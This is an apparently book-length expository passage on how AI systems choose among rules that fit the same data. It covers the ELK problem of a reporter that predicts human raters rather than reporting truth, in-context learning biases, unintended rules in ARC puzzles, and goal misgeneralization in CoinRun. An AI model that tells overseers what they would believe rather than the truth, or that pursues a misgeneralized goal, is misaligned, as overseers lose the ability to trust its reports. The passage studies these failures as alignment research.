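The speed prior would do little to favour the truthful reading in Christiano's 2021 example. The truthful reading would have to run 2^9,000 times faster than the rater-predicting one to make up for its 9,000-bit disadvantage. Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty that can be much harsher, because it adds the running time, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the quantity that training minimises. On a Bayesian reading, the prior then falls exponentially with running time instead of in inverse proportion to it.

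They hoped this would favour the translator because a simulator has to work through a person's reasoning about the whole video to answer even a simple question, while the translator can look up what the system has already inferred. But looking things up takes longer as the world model grows. In a model with ten trillion variables, even a question about one diamond might involve a great many of them. If the person's reasoning about the training examples is fairly easy to simulate, the simulator's running time stays constant and eventually becomes shorter than the translator's.

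Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this counterexample is less convincing than the one about length. Developers might find training questions that require a lot of human reasoning but are easy to answer from the world model. Difficulty alone isn't enough, because a question about an encrypted message would be hard for the simulator, but the translator probably couldn't read the message either. The report leaves open whether a suitable set of questions exists.

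Some later proposals tried to detect a simulator by testing whether it helped with other tasks that require predicting people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample, a scrambled simulator that would do badly on those tasks but still answer the training questions as a person would.

If they had to deploy a powerful system now, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any of them warned of tampering. A human simulator is unlikely to give a warning that a person watching the video wouldn't have given. This precaution is sensible because only one reporter needs to have learned to answer truthfully, and the developers don't have to know which one.

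### No guarantee from feedback alone

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, developers train a system to answer questions about the weather. They measure temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine, so they can't directly check its answers about whether the sun was out. A system that reports its best guess about the sun and one that predicts how the developers would judge each answer can receive the same rewards throughout training.

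The theorem, like the impossibility results about preferences, rules out a guarantee but not a high success rate, which would depend on the network's inductive bias. It also doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

### Is the truth really more expensive?

Christiano's figures of 10,000 and 1,000 bits are illustrative, and nobody has measured either. Hubinger thinks it quite plausible that an ordinary simplicity prior already produces a tie. A world model that includes people has to contain a lot of information about English, and the translation rules could reuse it. This wouldn't work if the world model described people neuron by neuron, because the information would be hard to extract. Reusing it could also go wrong if the world model described people's understanding together with their mistakes, since the easiest rules to copy would include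 the mistakes.

Research on trained networks gives some support to the optimistic view. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models could often estimate whether their own answers were right, and larger models did this better. In other experiments, researchers found, without using labels, a direction in a network's internal activity that tracked whether statements were true. If a network has one direction for what is true and another for what a rater would say, choosing either should take about the same number of bits, and most of the 9,000-bit gap would disappear.

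But to confirm that a direction represents whether a statement is true, researchers need statements they already know to be true or false. A well-informed person would usually judge those statements correctly, so the direction might instead represent what such a person would say. Christiano and colleagues raise the same concern about a single neuron that seems to represent the diamond, since it might instead represent whether a person *thinks* the diamond is there.

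A better test is to train a model on labels that are sometimes wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), a weaker language model labelled the training data for a stronger one. The stronger model's answers were more like those of a copy of itself trained on correct labels than like the weaker model's, although it had also picked up some of the weaker model's knowledge. It therefore didn't simply learn to imitate the weaker model, even though perfect imitation would have fitted the labels better than correct answers would.

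This is encouraging, but the conditions favoured the truthful reading. The stronger model had probably learned little about how that supervisor went wrong, so the supervisor's mistakes would have been hard to predict. Language models learn a great deal about human mistakes from their training text, which could make a human rater much easier to predict. The result also doesn't show what would happen with questions that no available rater can answer.

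*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling the model during training how reliable the oversight behind each answer is. Developers would then ask the deployed model for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. Like Christiano's careful labelling process, this adds evidence that can separate the truth from an ordinary rater's opinion. But none of the training labels come from an ideal evaluator, so the model could still respond with either the true answer or the answer it would expect from someone a little more careful than its best rater.

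## Labels that fit two rules and what language models assume

Error-free labels fit both the truthful reading and the rater-predicting one, so only the prior can favor one over the other. Researchers can create the same situation in a single prompt by showing a language model a few labelled examples that fit two rules equally well, then asking it to label an item on which the rules disagree. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it has to infer the rule from the prompt, a process called *in-context learning*.

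| Sentence | Label shown | "X if there is an animal" | "X if it is outdoors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hawk is in the canyon | X | X | X |
| The director is in the museum | Y | Y | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow | none | Y | X |

A model that labels the hiker X favours the place rule, and one that answers Y favours the animal rule, but the label doesn't show how strongly. If a model always returns its most probable label, it will answer Y whether it gives the animal rule a probability of 51 per cent or 99 per cent.

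### People, models and an ideal learner

The sentences come from AmbiBench, a benchmark that Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. It has six rules in three pairs. One pair is about the subject and the place, another about a religious leader and the pronoun "he" or "she", and the last about proper nouns and negation.

In the first test, people and models saw two labelled sentences and had to label a third. The instruction either named the feature that mattered or replaced it with "[category withheld]". Without the name, people and many of the models were right about half the time. We'd expect this because an answer that is right under one rule of a pair is wrong under the other, so a learner's scores on the two rules should add up to about 100 per cent.

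The exception was negation, where people scored 100 per cent without being told the rule. They seem to find the word "not" an obvious way to sort sentences, and the models did not share this preference. Anyone who always sorts by negation gets every answer wrong when the intended rule is about proper nouns. The result also comes from few people, with 84 participants split across six rules and two kinds of instruction, or about seven for each combination.

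When the instruction did name the feature, people were perfect on five of the six rules. Two large OpenAI models trained further on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without feedback training did poorly, and so did smaller models with it.

The second test withheld the rule but gave 20 examples, one at a time. Each new sentence has an even chance of separating the two rules, so after five examples only one sequence in 16 is still ambiguous. Tamkin and colleagues compared the models and 96 people with a Bayesian oracle that guesses until the examples identify the rule and then makes no mistakes. Text-davinci-002 did better than the people, some of whom may have been tired or distracted, but every model fell well short of the oracle. Feedback training greatly improved the largest model but made a medium-sized one worse, so neither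 size nor feedback was enough by itself.

Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the feedback data happened to include ambiguous examples. To check, they fine-tuned plain GPT-3 on 272 ambiguous prompts built from four of the rules, then tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and did better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts without the ambiguity made no difference. The features in the test had never appeared in the fine-tuning, so the model can't have learned which of them people prefer. It had apparently learned to treat both rules as possible until an example distinguished them.

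A model could follow a rule without being able to name it. After 20 examples, the best models sometimes identified the withheld category when it was religious leaders or proper nouns, but struggled with the other four categories. A user couldn't have relied on asking the model which rule it had inferred.

### Sentiment or punctuation?

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with real text in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Each prompt had 16 examples. For instance, eight positive film reviews might be labeled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. The test items were 1,200 texts on which the two rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

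Plain GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 generally sorted reviews by sentiment rather than by topic, length, final punctuation mark or whether the review contained the word "food". With online comments, neither model had a clear bias toward sorting by toxicity or by the alternatives, such as which religion the comment mentioned.

The models differed on pairs of sentences where the conventional task is to say whether the second follows from the first. The table shows how often each model followed an alternative rule instead.

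| Alternative rule | Plain GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Government document or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Government document or telephone call | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Whether the sentences overlap in wording | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Which sentence is longer | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Whether the second contains a negation | 41.9% | 34.7% |

Text-davinci-002 leaned towards the conventional task in every row. Si and colleagues suggest that this came from *instruction tuning* (further training on instructions and good responses to them), which may have included similar tasks. The two models also had different pretraining data, so the tuning may not explain the whole change.

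A preference for short programs doesn't explain even plain GPT-3's choices. A very short program can compare two lengths or search for "not", yet the model had little or no preference for either rule. It most strongly preferred the rule based on the kind of document, which is much harder to write as code.

Si and colleagues then tried four ways of changing which rule the models used. They replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful label words such as "short" and "long", added an instruction stating the rule, added an explanation to each example, or replaced eight of the 16 examples with ones that fitted only the intended rule. The table shows how often the models used the intended rule, averaged over tasks. The columns for the conventional rule leave out sentiment, which the models already preferred.

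| | Conventional rule, GPT-3 | Conventional rule, text-davinci-002 | Alternative rule, GPT-3 | Alternative rule, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | 51.4% | 66.2% | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 41.1% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 53.9% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Eight clear examples | 52.4% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 51.6% |

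Instructions barely helped plain GPT-3 but helped text-davinci-002 a lot. Even when the prompt stated an unconventional rule outright, though, text-davinci-002 used it only 55 per cent of the time. It kept sorting reviews by sentiment when both the instructions and clear examples pointed to punctuation. Label words raised its use of the government-or-fiction rule from 28.7 to 95.5 per cent, but lowered its use of the length rule from 27.3 to 22.8 per cent.

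A strong prior can't be the whole explanation. If a learner allows for one wrong label in 20, each clear example favours the intended rule by 19 to 1, and eight favour it by about 17 billion to 1. That would overwhelm any reasonable prior, yet text-davinci-002 reached only 51.6 per cent. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a familiar task. If so, an unfamiliar rule is much like a goal missing from an assistant's list, and more evidence for it may not help.

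### What instruction tuning changes

Flipping the labels is a harsher test, because the prompt calls positive reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that instruction-tuned models were better than models without instruction tuning at learning which labels went with which inputs, but worse at following flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored this ability by training models on examples labeled with arbitrary symbols. These models could follow flipped labels on some datasets, although their training had included none.

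Small models still had trouble with flipped labels in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025). On two sets of film reviews, their answers matched the flipped labels 51.6 and 52.6 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The paper also emphasises that no answer matched both the true label and the flipped one, but this is impossible when the two labels are opposites. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona.

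Tuning also seems to concentrate the prior. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 50 translations of each ambiguous sentence from each model. Plain models tended to produce several readings, while instruction-tuned ones tended to settle on one, usually a common one. This may partly explain why Richter and Papadakis so often got ten programs that behaved identically.

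### Do models look for the simplest explanation?

Sun and Saparov (2025) tested this directly in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, using invented categories so that the models couldn't rely on world knowledge. In one puzzle, rompuses and sarpers are kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy". The simplest explanation is that all dalpists are rainy. Saying separately that rompuses, sarpers and Jerry are rainy also explains the three observations, but it takes three hypotheses instead of one.

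An answer was *weakly* correct if it explained every observation and *strongly* correct if it was also the simplest explanation. A quality score measured how much work each hypothesis did:

quality = (average uses per hypothesis in the answer) / (average uses per hypothesis in the simplest explanation)

"Dalpists are rainy" explains three observations and scores 1. Each of the three separate hypotheses explains one, so that answer scores 1/3.

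With one missing fact and one level of categories, more than 80 per cent of every model's answers were the simplest explanation of all the observations. With several missing facts, adding a second level reduced accuracy from above 80 to below 50 per cent for every model except GPT-4o. With four levels, at least 20 per cent of each model's answers explained all the observations, but very few were the simplest explanation. A 2026 revision added two reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5.4. In the smaller puzzles, they almost always explained the observations but found the simplest explanation noticeably less often, and their accuracy at finding it fell faster as the puzzles grew.

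Sun and Saparov list four common mistakes. Models reversed a relationship ("all mammals are cats"), added hypotheses that the others already implied, restated an observation as its own explanation, or invented categories and names. Reversals and inventions are failures of reasoning, so they reveal little about what a model prefers. The redundant hypotheses and restated observations are better evidence, because a learner with a dependable simplicity prior would have dropped them.

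Models can learn to prefer simpler hypotheses. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that transformers trained on tasks of several levels of complexity consistently chose the simplest kind of hypothesis that could account for the examples.

### Reading a prior from a chain of guesses

All these tests compare rules that a researcher thought of in advance. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use to recover a whole prior from people. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked what age he would live to. If it answered 80, they picked a random age from 1 to 80 and asked again with that age. They ran 100 of these chains for 12 rounds each.

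If the model draws each guess from its posterior, the guesses eventually follow its prior. Suppose the guesses h already follow the prior, P(h). Drawing data d from P(d | h) gives pairs (h, d) with probability P(d | h) × P(h). Replacing each h with a new guess drawn from P(h | d) leaves the distribution of pairs unchanged, so the guesses still follow P(h). Chains that start from a different distribution of guesses gradually move towards P(h).

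The kitchen example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model's prior gives pasta 80 per cent and a rice dish 20 per cent, and 90 per cent of pasta cooks and 30 per cent of rice cooks start by boiling water. We begin every chain with rice, draw whether the cook boils water, ask the model to guess the dish, and repeat with the dish it guessed. The share of pasta guesses rises from 0 to 53, 71, 77 and 79 per cent, and settles at 80, the model's prior. The experimenter has to know the likelihood, which here is how often each kind of cook boils water. To recover a prior over users' goals, someone would have to know how people with each goal word their requests.

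GPT-4's priors for quantities such as lifespans, film takings and the lengths of pharaohs' reigns resembled those that earlier studies had found in people. Zhu and Griffiths also asked GPT-4 how strongly certain proteins affected a gene, and compared how well three priors explained its answers. The prior recovered from the chains correlated with the answers at 0.86 when the protein promoted the gene's activity and 0.79 when it prevented it. The correlations were 0.85 and 0.72 for a uniform prior, and 0.79 and 0.68 for a prior based on simplicity, which favours a few strong causes.

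The method can also recover a prior that the model doesn't have. When Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 about coins, the chains ended near all heads or all tails, which would suggest a prior that most coins are completely biased. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers another explanation. Suppose a model given 7 heads in 10 tosses predicts 70 in 100. The next ten tosses, drawn at that rate, may give 8 heads or 6, and the number keeps changing until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. A chain that starts with 7 heads will end at all heads 70 per cent of the time, whatever the model's prior about coins.

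Cui and Yu therefore suggest varying the starting point, because a real prior should give the same result each time. GPT-4o-mini's chains ended where the copying explanation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chains ended around half heads from every starting point, which looks like a real prior. For lifespans, all six models they tested gave consistent results from every starting point, so those priors are more credible than the one about coins.

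### Current models with stated priors

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models' predictions broadly followed Bayes' rule as they saw more coin tosses, and that most errors came from badly calibrated priors. The tosses influenced the predictions more than an explicit statement about the coin's bias did.

Newer models can do better if they reason first. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, asked models to predict the next number in a series. The prompt gave a prior for the series' mean, such as a normal distribution centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 10. Individual numbers varied around the mean with a standard deviation of 60, so the description was as precise as 60²/10², or 36, examples. If two examples average 600, the best prediction is

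(36 × 510 + 2 × 600) / 38 ≈ 515

Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of the value that a Bayesian predictor would get from this description. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B got all of it. When the prompt added that the description had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 again matched the Bayesian predictor, but only with reasoning. These models can evidently combine a prior with evidence when the prompt states the prior in numbers, which real instructions almost never do.

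Without reasoning, examples can do little to steer models that read images. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) wrote the name of one object across a picture of another and asked which option best described the image. People chose the option that matched the word 32.5 per cent of the time, and Gemma-4-12B did so 6.6 per cent of the time. A prompt directing the model to the text raised its rate to 98.7 per cent, while five examples raised it only to 39.1 per cent. A smaller Gemma model went from 10.8 to 99.6 per cent with the prompt, but fell to 6.5 per cent with the examples.

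*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 still tends to say that one sentence follows from another when the two are similar.

### Short rules and common requests

The shortest rule is often also the most common one, and then a model's choice of it doesn't show whether its prior favours short rules or common ones. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) gave a model examples such as 2 for the pair 2, 5 and 4 for the pair 4, 3, which fit both "take the first number" and "take the even number". The model never chose the even number in the test pairs, although it did so 94 per cent of the time when the examples ruled out the first number. Taking the first item is both shorter to write in most programming languages and something people want more often.

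A prior that favours short programs and one that favours common requests make different predictions about reviews. One line of code can check for a final exclamation mark, but nobody can write a short program that recognises a positive review. The models chose sentiment, which people ask about far more often. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares making an acronym from the first letter of each word with making one from the second letter, which takes essentially the same program. Earlier models were much worse at the second-letter task, which is rarer. OpenAI's o1 did far better on such variants but was still sensitive to how common a task was. The prompts stated these tasks clearly, so how common a task is affects how well models carry out a request as well as how they guess what is being requested.

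The evidence fits a prior over what people usually ask for much better than one over program length, especially after instruction tuning. A defender of Occam's razor could reply that sentiment may have a short description inside a network trained on millions of reviews. Like the built-in operations of FlashFill++, that description would be short because of what people write about.

An assistant that assumes the most common request can still guess wrong. Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 for commands that create online storage for a company's staff. Both examples in the prompt had Japanese names and a data centre in Japan. For a new employee, the model sometimes kept the Japanese data centre and sometimes chose another, and it switched far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one more example with a name of the same origin made the model almost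 perfectly consistent, but in a long command the user might not notice that anything needed correcting.

People with unusual requests can't rely on the prior, so they need to supply stronger evidence. Even a precise description may not be enough if the model has reason to doubt that it applies. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' calculations, a description that is certain to be about the right task is worth 106 examples, but only 4.7 if there is a 10 per cent chance that it isn't. Examples let the model check whether the description applies, so when the model also has 100 examples, the same doubtful description is worth another 83.5.

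## Grid puzzles solved by unintended rules

Ambiguous labels can show which of two rules a model prefers, but a researcher has to think of both rules in advance. Grid puzzles allow far more rules, and a solver can describe in words the one it used. The best-known collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid.

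Many rules fit the same few example pairs, so the puzzles' makers need a way to decide which one counts. For ARC, Chollet relied on concepts he considered close to innate in people, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and goals. He also assumed that a simple combination of these concepts describes a puzzle better than a complicated one, so the intended rule is supposed to be the shortest one that can be expressed in them. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) say that for *ARCANA*, a similar benchmark, they choose the rule that people find most natural when several fit.

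### Grading the rule as well as the answer

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) checked whether models that solve grid puzzles have found the intended rules. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". The models received each grid as a table of digits in the text condition, with a different digit for each colour, and as a picture in the image condition. In both conditions, the researchers asked for the finished grid and a rule in words.

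The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. A *correct-intended* rule fits the examples and uses the concept the puzzle's designers intended. A *correct-unintended* rule also fits the examples but relies on something else. An *incorrect* rule doesn't fit the examples. Four graders independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of graders agreed 84.8 per cent of the time on average, so some of the classifications are debatable.

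For comparison, Beger and colleagues graded rules from an earlier study, in which people saw the puzzles as pictures. The models in the table could write and run Python code.

| | Right grids, text | Right grids, images | Right grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 27.2% (text) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 27.6% (text) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 18.6% (text) |
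| People | not tested | 73% | 7.3% (images) |

The graders couldn't classify 18.8 per cent of the rules that people gave with right answers. Leaving those out raises the figure for people from 7.3 to 8.9 per cent, which is still well below the models' figures.

Of the models' rules that fitted the examples, about 30 per cent were unintended when the puzzles were presented as text and 27 per cent when they were presented as images. With text, the share was 70.6 per cent for puzzles about top and bottom in three dimensions and 52.3 per cent for puzzles about cleaning up a pattern. The models' rules mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often than people's rules did, and objects and shapes much less often.

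### The shape at the bottom of the stack

These three unintended rules all come from the text condition:

| What the puzzle is about | Unintended rule | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes | Find the colour with the lowest density, meaning its number of cells divided by the area of the box around them | Claude |
| The colour in the middle of a row | List the colours that occur least often and take the one with the second-lowest number | Claude |
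| Removing the top and bottom objects | Remove the two smallest shapes, using colour numbers to break ties | Gemini |

The density rule often works because covering a shape hides some of its cells. Suppose a 2-by-2 blue square lies on a 4-by-4 red square. Red has 12 visible cells in a box of 16, a density of 0.75, and blue has a density of 1, so the rule correctly picks red as the bottom shape. But if a five-cell blue plus sign lies on a 5-by-5 red square, red has a density of 20/25, or 0.8, while blue fills only five of the nine cells in its box, a density of 0.56. The rule then wrongly picks blue as the bottom shape.

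Claude's rule for finding the middle colour fails when that colour doesn't have the second-lowest number. ARC usually numbers blue 1, red 2 and green 3. In the row blue, red, green, each colour occurs once and red has the second-lowest number, so the rule correctly picks red. In the row red, blue, green, the rule still picks red, although the middle colour is blue.

A preference for short rules probably would have helped with the row, because taking the middle item needs less code than counting and sorting the colours. With the stack, it might well have made things worse, because dividing one count by another takes less code than working out which shape continues underneath another, unless the language already has an operation for overlapping objects.

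### Right grids from unintended rules

An unintended rule can still give the right answer for the test grid. We can see how often this happened from the percentages that Beger and colleagues report for o3 in the text condition, converted here into numbers of puzzles:

| o3's rule | Puzzles | Right grid |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 275 | 264 (96%) |
| Unintended | 137 | 76 (55%) |
| Incorrect | 65 | 23 (35%) |
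| Unclear or missing | 3 | 0 |

Someone who scored only the grids would count the 76 right answers from unintended rules as successes and have no reason to suspect o3's prior. The other 61 unintended rules fitted every example but failed on the new grid. More test grids don't always expose an unintended rule. Claude's density rule would also have worked on the other two test grids for the same examples, because density happened to correlate with depth in those too.

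o3 could often find the intended rule. Over all its text runs, it gave an intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 puzzles, compared with 275 in the single run above. Much of the difficulty was therefore in choosing between rules it was able to produce, as with the spreadsheet systems that had the right program on their shortlist and ranked another one first.

When the puzzles were shown as images, scoring the grids alone understated how often the models found an intended rule. o3 stated an intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles but completed only 29.2 per cent of the grids correctly. It often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place.

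These conclusions assume that the stated rules reflect how the models reached their answers. In more than 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked, the grid matched the stated rule. This is good evidence for the assumption, though a model could still reach an answer one way and describe another.

The comparison with people is less secure because people saw only pictures, and they might also have noticed patterns in the numbers if they had seen tables of digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that others had used high scores on the digit tables to claim that models reason with humanlike concepts.

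The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 the original ARC puzzles with the ten digits replaced by symbols such as "?" and "&". Its score fell from 77.2 to 63.2 per cent in one run and from 80.8 to 67.1 per cent in another. The digits are arbitrary codes for colours, so a solver that used only the intended concepts should have done equally well with symbols. However, some of the drop may come from difficulty reading an unfamiliar format, and the researchers did not grade GPT-5.2's rules.

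### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) tests how well a preference for short programs can solve puzzles with almost no data. Its solver, CompressARC, learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It looks for a short program that prints the whole puzzle, including a grid where the answer is missing. The program can print anything there, and CompressARC gives that grid as its answer.

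*MADIL* (2025), which describes another solver based on compression, gives the quantity to minimise as

L(M, E) = L(M) + L(E | M)

Here M is a candidate rule and E is the set of examples. L(M) is the length of the rule, and L(E | M) is the number of bits needed to reproduce the examples given the rule. Writing out a 10 by 10 grid in ten possible colours takes 100 × log₂ 10, or about 332 bits. If a rule predicts every cell but one, correcting that cell takes about 10 bits: 6.6 to identify the cell and 3.2 to choose among the other nine colours. Making the rule longer is therefore worthwhile if it adds fewer than about 10 bits for each mistake it removes.

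Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Liao and Gu fixed most of the program in advance. In their method, CompressARC, a small neural network with 76,000 parameters turns a block of random numbers into a complete puzzle. CompressARC adds up the information the block has to carry and the corrections needed to get the known cells right. It then adjusts the network and the block to reduce this total over 2,000 steps, which takes about 20 minutes. The missing grid adds nothing to the total, so the network fills it in using whatever regularities helped it compress the rest.

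In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and a box's colour depends on which side of the grid it is on. By the end, the block held the positions of the lines and a table matching directions to colours. A person would describe the rule very similarly, so here a short description led to the intended rule.

With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20 per cent of ARC's 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75 per cent of the 400 easier training puzzles. A standard image-processing network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75 per cent of the evaluation set. Compression may not explain the whole gap, because CompressARC's network also differed from the standard one.

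Liao and Gu built much knowledge about ARC into the network, using the training puzzles as a guide. The network treats recoloured, rotated and mirrored versions of a puzzle alike, so a rule that depended on the numerical order of the colours would need extra bits. It also has special operations, such as shifting a pattern by one cell. CompressARC can fill in gaps, crop grids and join dots with lines. It can't count, rotate shapes, tell whether a region is connected or work out what an agent in the grid would do, although all of these are among the themes Chollet built ARC around. When the intended rule has no short description in the network's terms, compression has to favour some other rule.

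CompressARC's measure of length also leaves out the network's parameters, which are different for each puzzle. Even at one bit each, they would take 76,000 bits, while writing out seven of ARC's largest grids cell by cell would take about 21,000 bits. The full program is therefore longer than the puzzle it is supposed to compress, and the method depends heavily on which patterns the network learns easily. Liao and Gu call the omission "somewhat reckless" and think counting the parameters might improve the results.

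Learning from other puzzles seems to help. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on all the puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. The network solved 44 per cent of the evaluation set, more than twice CompressARC's score. The two networks differ in other ways, but we'd expect this result if a prior learned from many puzzles beats one designed by hand.

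Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a solver that uses no neural network. It searches for the programs that best compress a puzzle, guided by hand-written routines for spotting the kinds of pattern that people notice. One section of the paper is titled "Compression Is Not All You Need". The solver scored 13.33 per cent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC.

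### Scores at the end of 2026

ARC-AGI-2 is now close to solved. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24 per cent on its private puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score reached 91.25 per cent in December 2026, when four teams passed 85 per cent. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system in which several agents write and test programs, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. It scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. Testing a program on a puzzle's examples eliminates rules that don't fit them, but an unintended rule that fits all the examples will still pass.

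The scores put a limit on how common unintended rules can be. When o3 used an unintended rule, its grid was wrong about 45 per cent of the time. If the same were true on ARC-AGI-2, a solver that got 8.75 per cent of its answers wrong could be using unintended rules on at most about 20 per cent of the puzzles. The true limit could be higher or lower, because the puzzles are different and solvers get two guesses at each.

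No one appears to have published a similar grading of rules from the strongest models of late 2026, and Beger and colleagues list the lack of newer models as a limitation of their study. The closest work concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, along with the models' reasoning. Both models scored below 1 per cent, so the analysis explains failures and can't show how often a success relied on an unintended rule.

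Newer models do far better at these games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent for that model in September 2026, and Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2 per cent by December with the same standard software. Researchers now have enough successes to grade the rules behind them.

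## Training data as an instruction

A large set of examples can leave the goal as open as the few examples in a grid puzzle do. A neural network may train on a hundred thousand levels of a game that all fit two goals equally well. The training set is then an instruction that doesn't settle which goal is intended, and the network's inductive bias acts as the prior.

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play it by *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels, so pursuing either "get the coin" or "go to the end" earned the same reward.

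When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the networks still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. Unlike Alice, who forgot to mention the vase, these designers had left nothing out of the reward. But no training level distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end, just as error-free labels can't distinguish the truthful reading from the rater-predicting one.

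Langosco and colleagues use a form of inverse planning to distinguish pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence. In a small grid world, they calculated how probable a walker's path would be if the walker were heading for a particular square, and how probable it would be if the walker had no destination. The path of a walker that went to where the goal used to be was several million times as probable if it had a destination than if it had none. Another walker had memorised its moves and got lost, and its path was about 20 times as probable if it had no destination.

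A score alone can hide the problem by looking like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained on the usual levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because a player running to the end will often hit the coin by accident. In one level, the network jumped against the right-hand wall over and over with the coin in plain view behind it.

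### Going right or reaching the wall

"Go to the end" is only a guess about what the networks learned, since "keep moving right" and "get to the wall" also fit the training levels. Langosco and colleagues could tell these apart because their system has two parts, an *actor* that chooses the moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, past the spot that the critic rated highest. The actor and the critic had learned different unintended goals from the same levels.

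In another test, a network trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. We can't call this a mistake, because the designers could have meant either. But it shows that networks learn some features more readily than others in training, as language models do from examples in a prompt.

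### What makes a goal simple for a network?

The designers wanted only the coin, and in English "get the coin" is shorter than the unintended goal, "go to the end of the level". A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, calls the unintended goal clearly simpler, but it compares "go to the end" with "pick up the coin and go to the end", which is longer because it contains the first goal.

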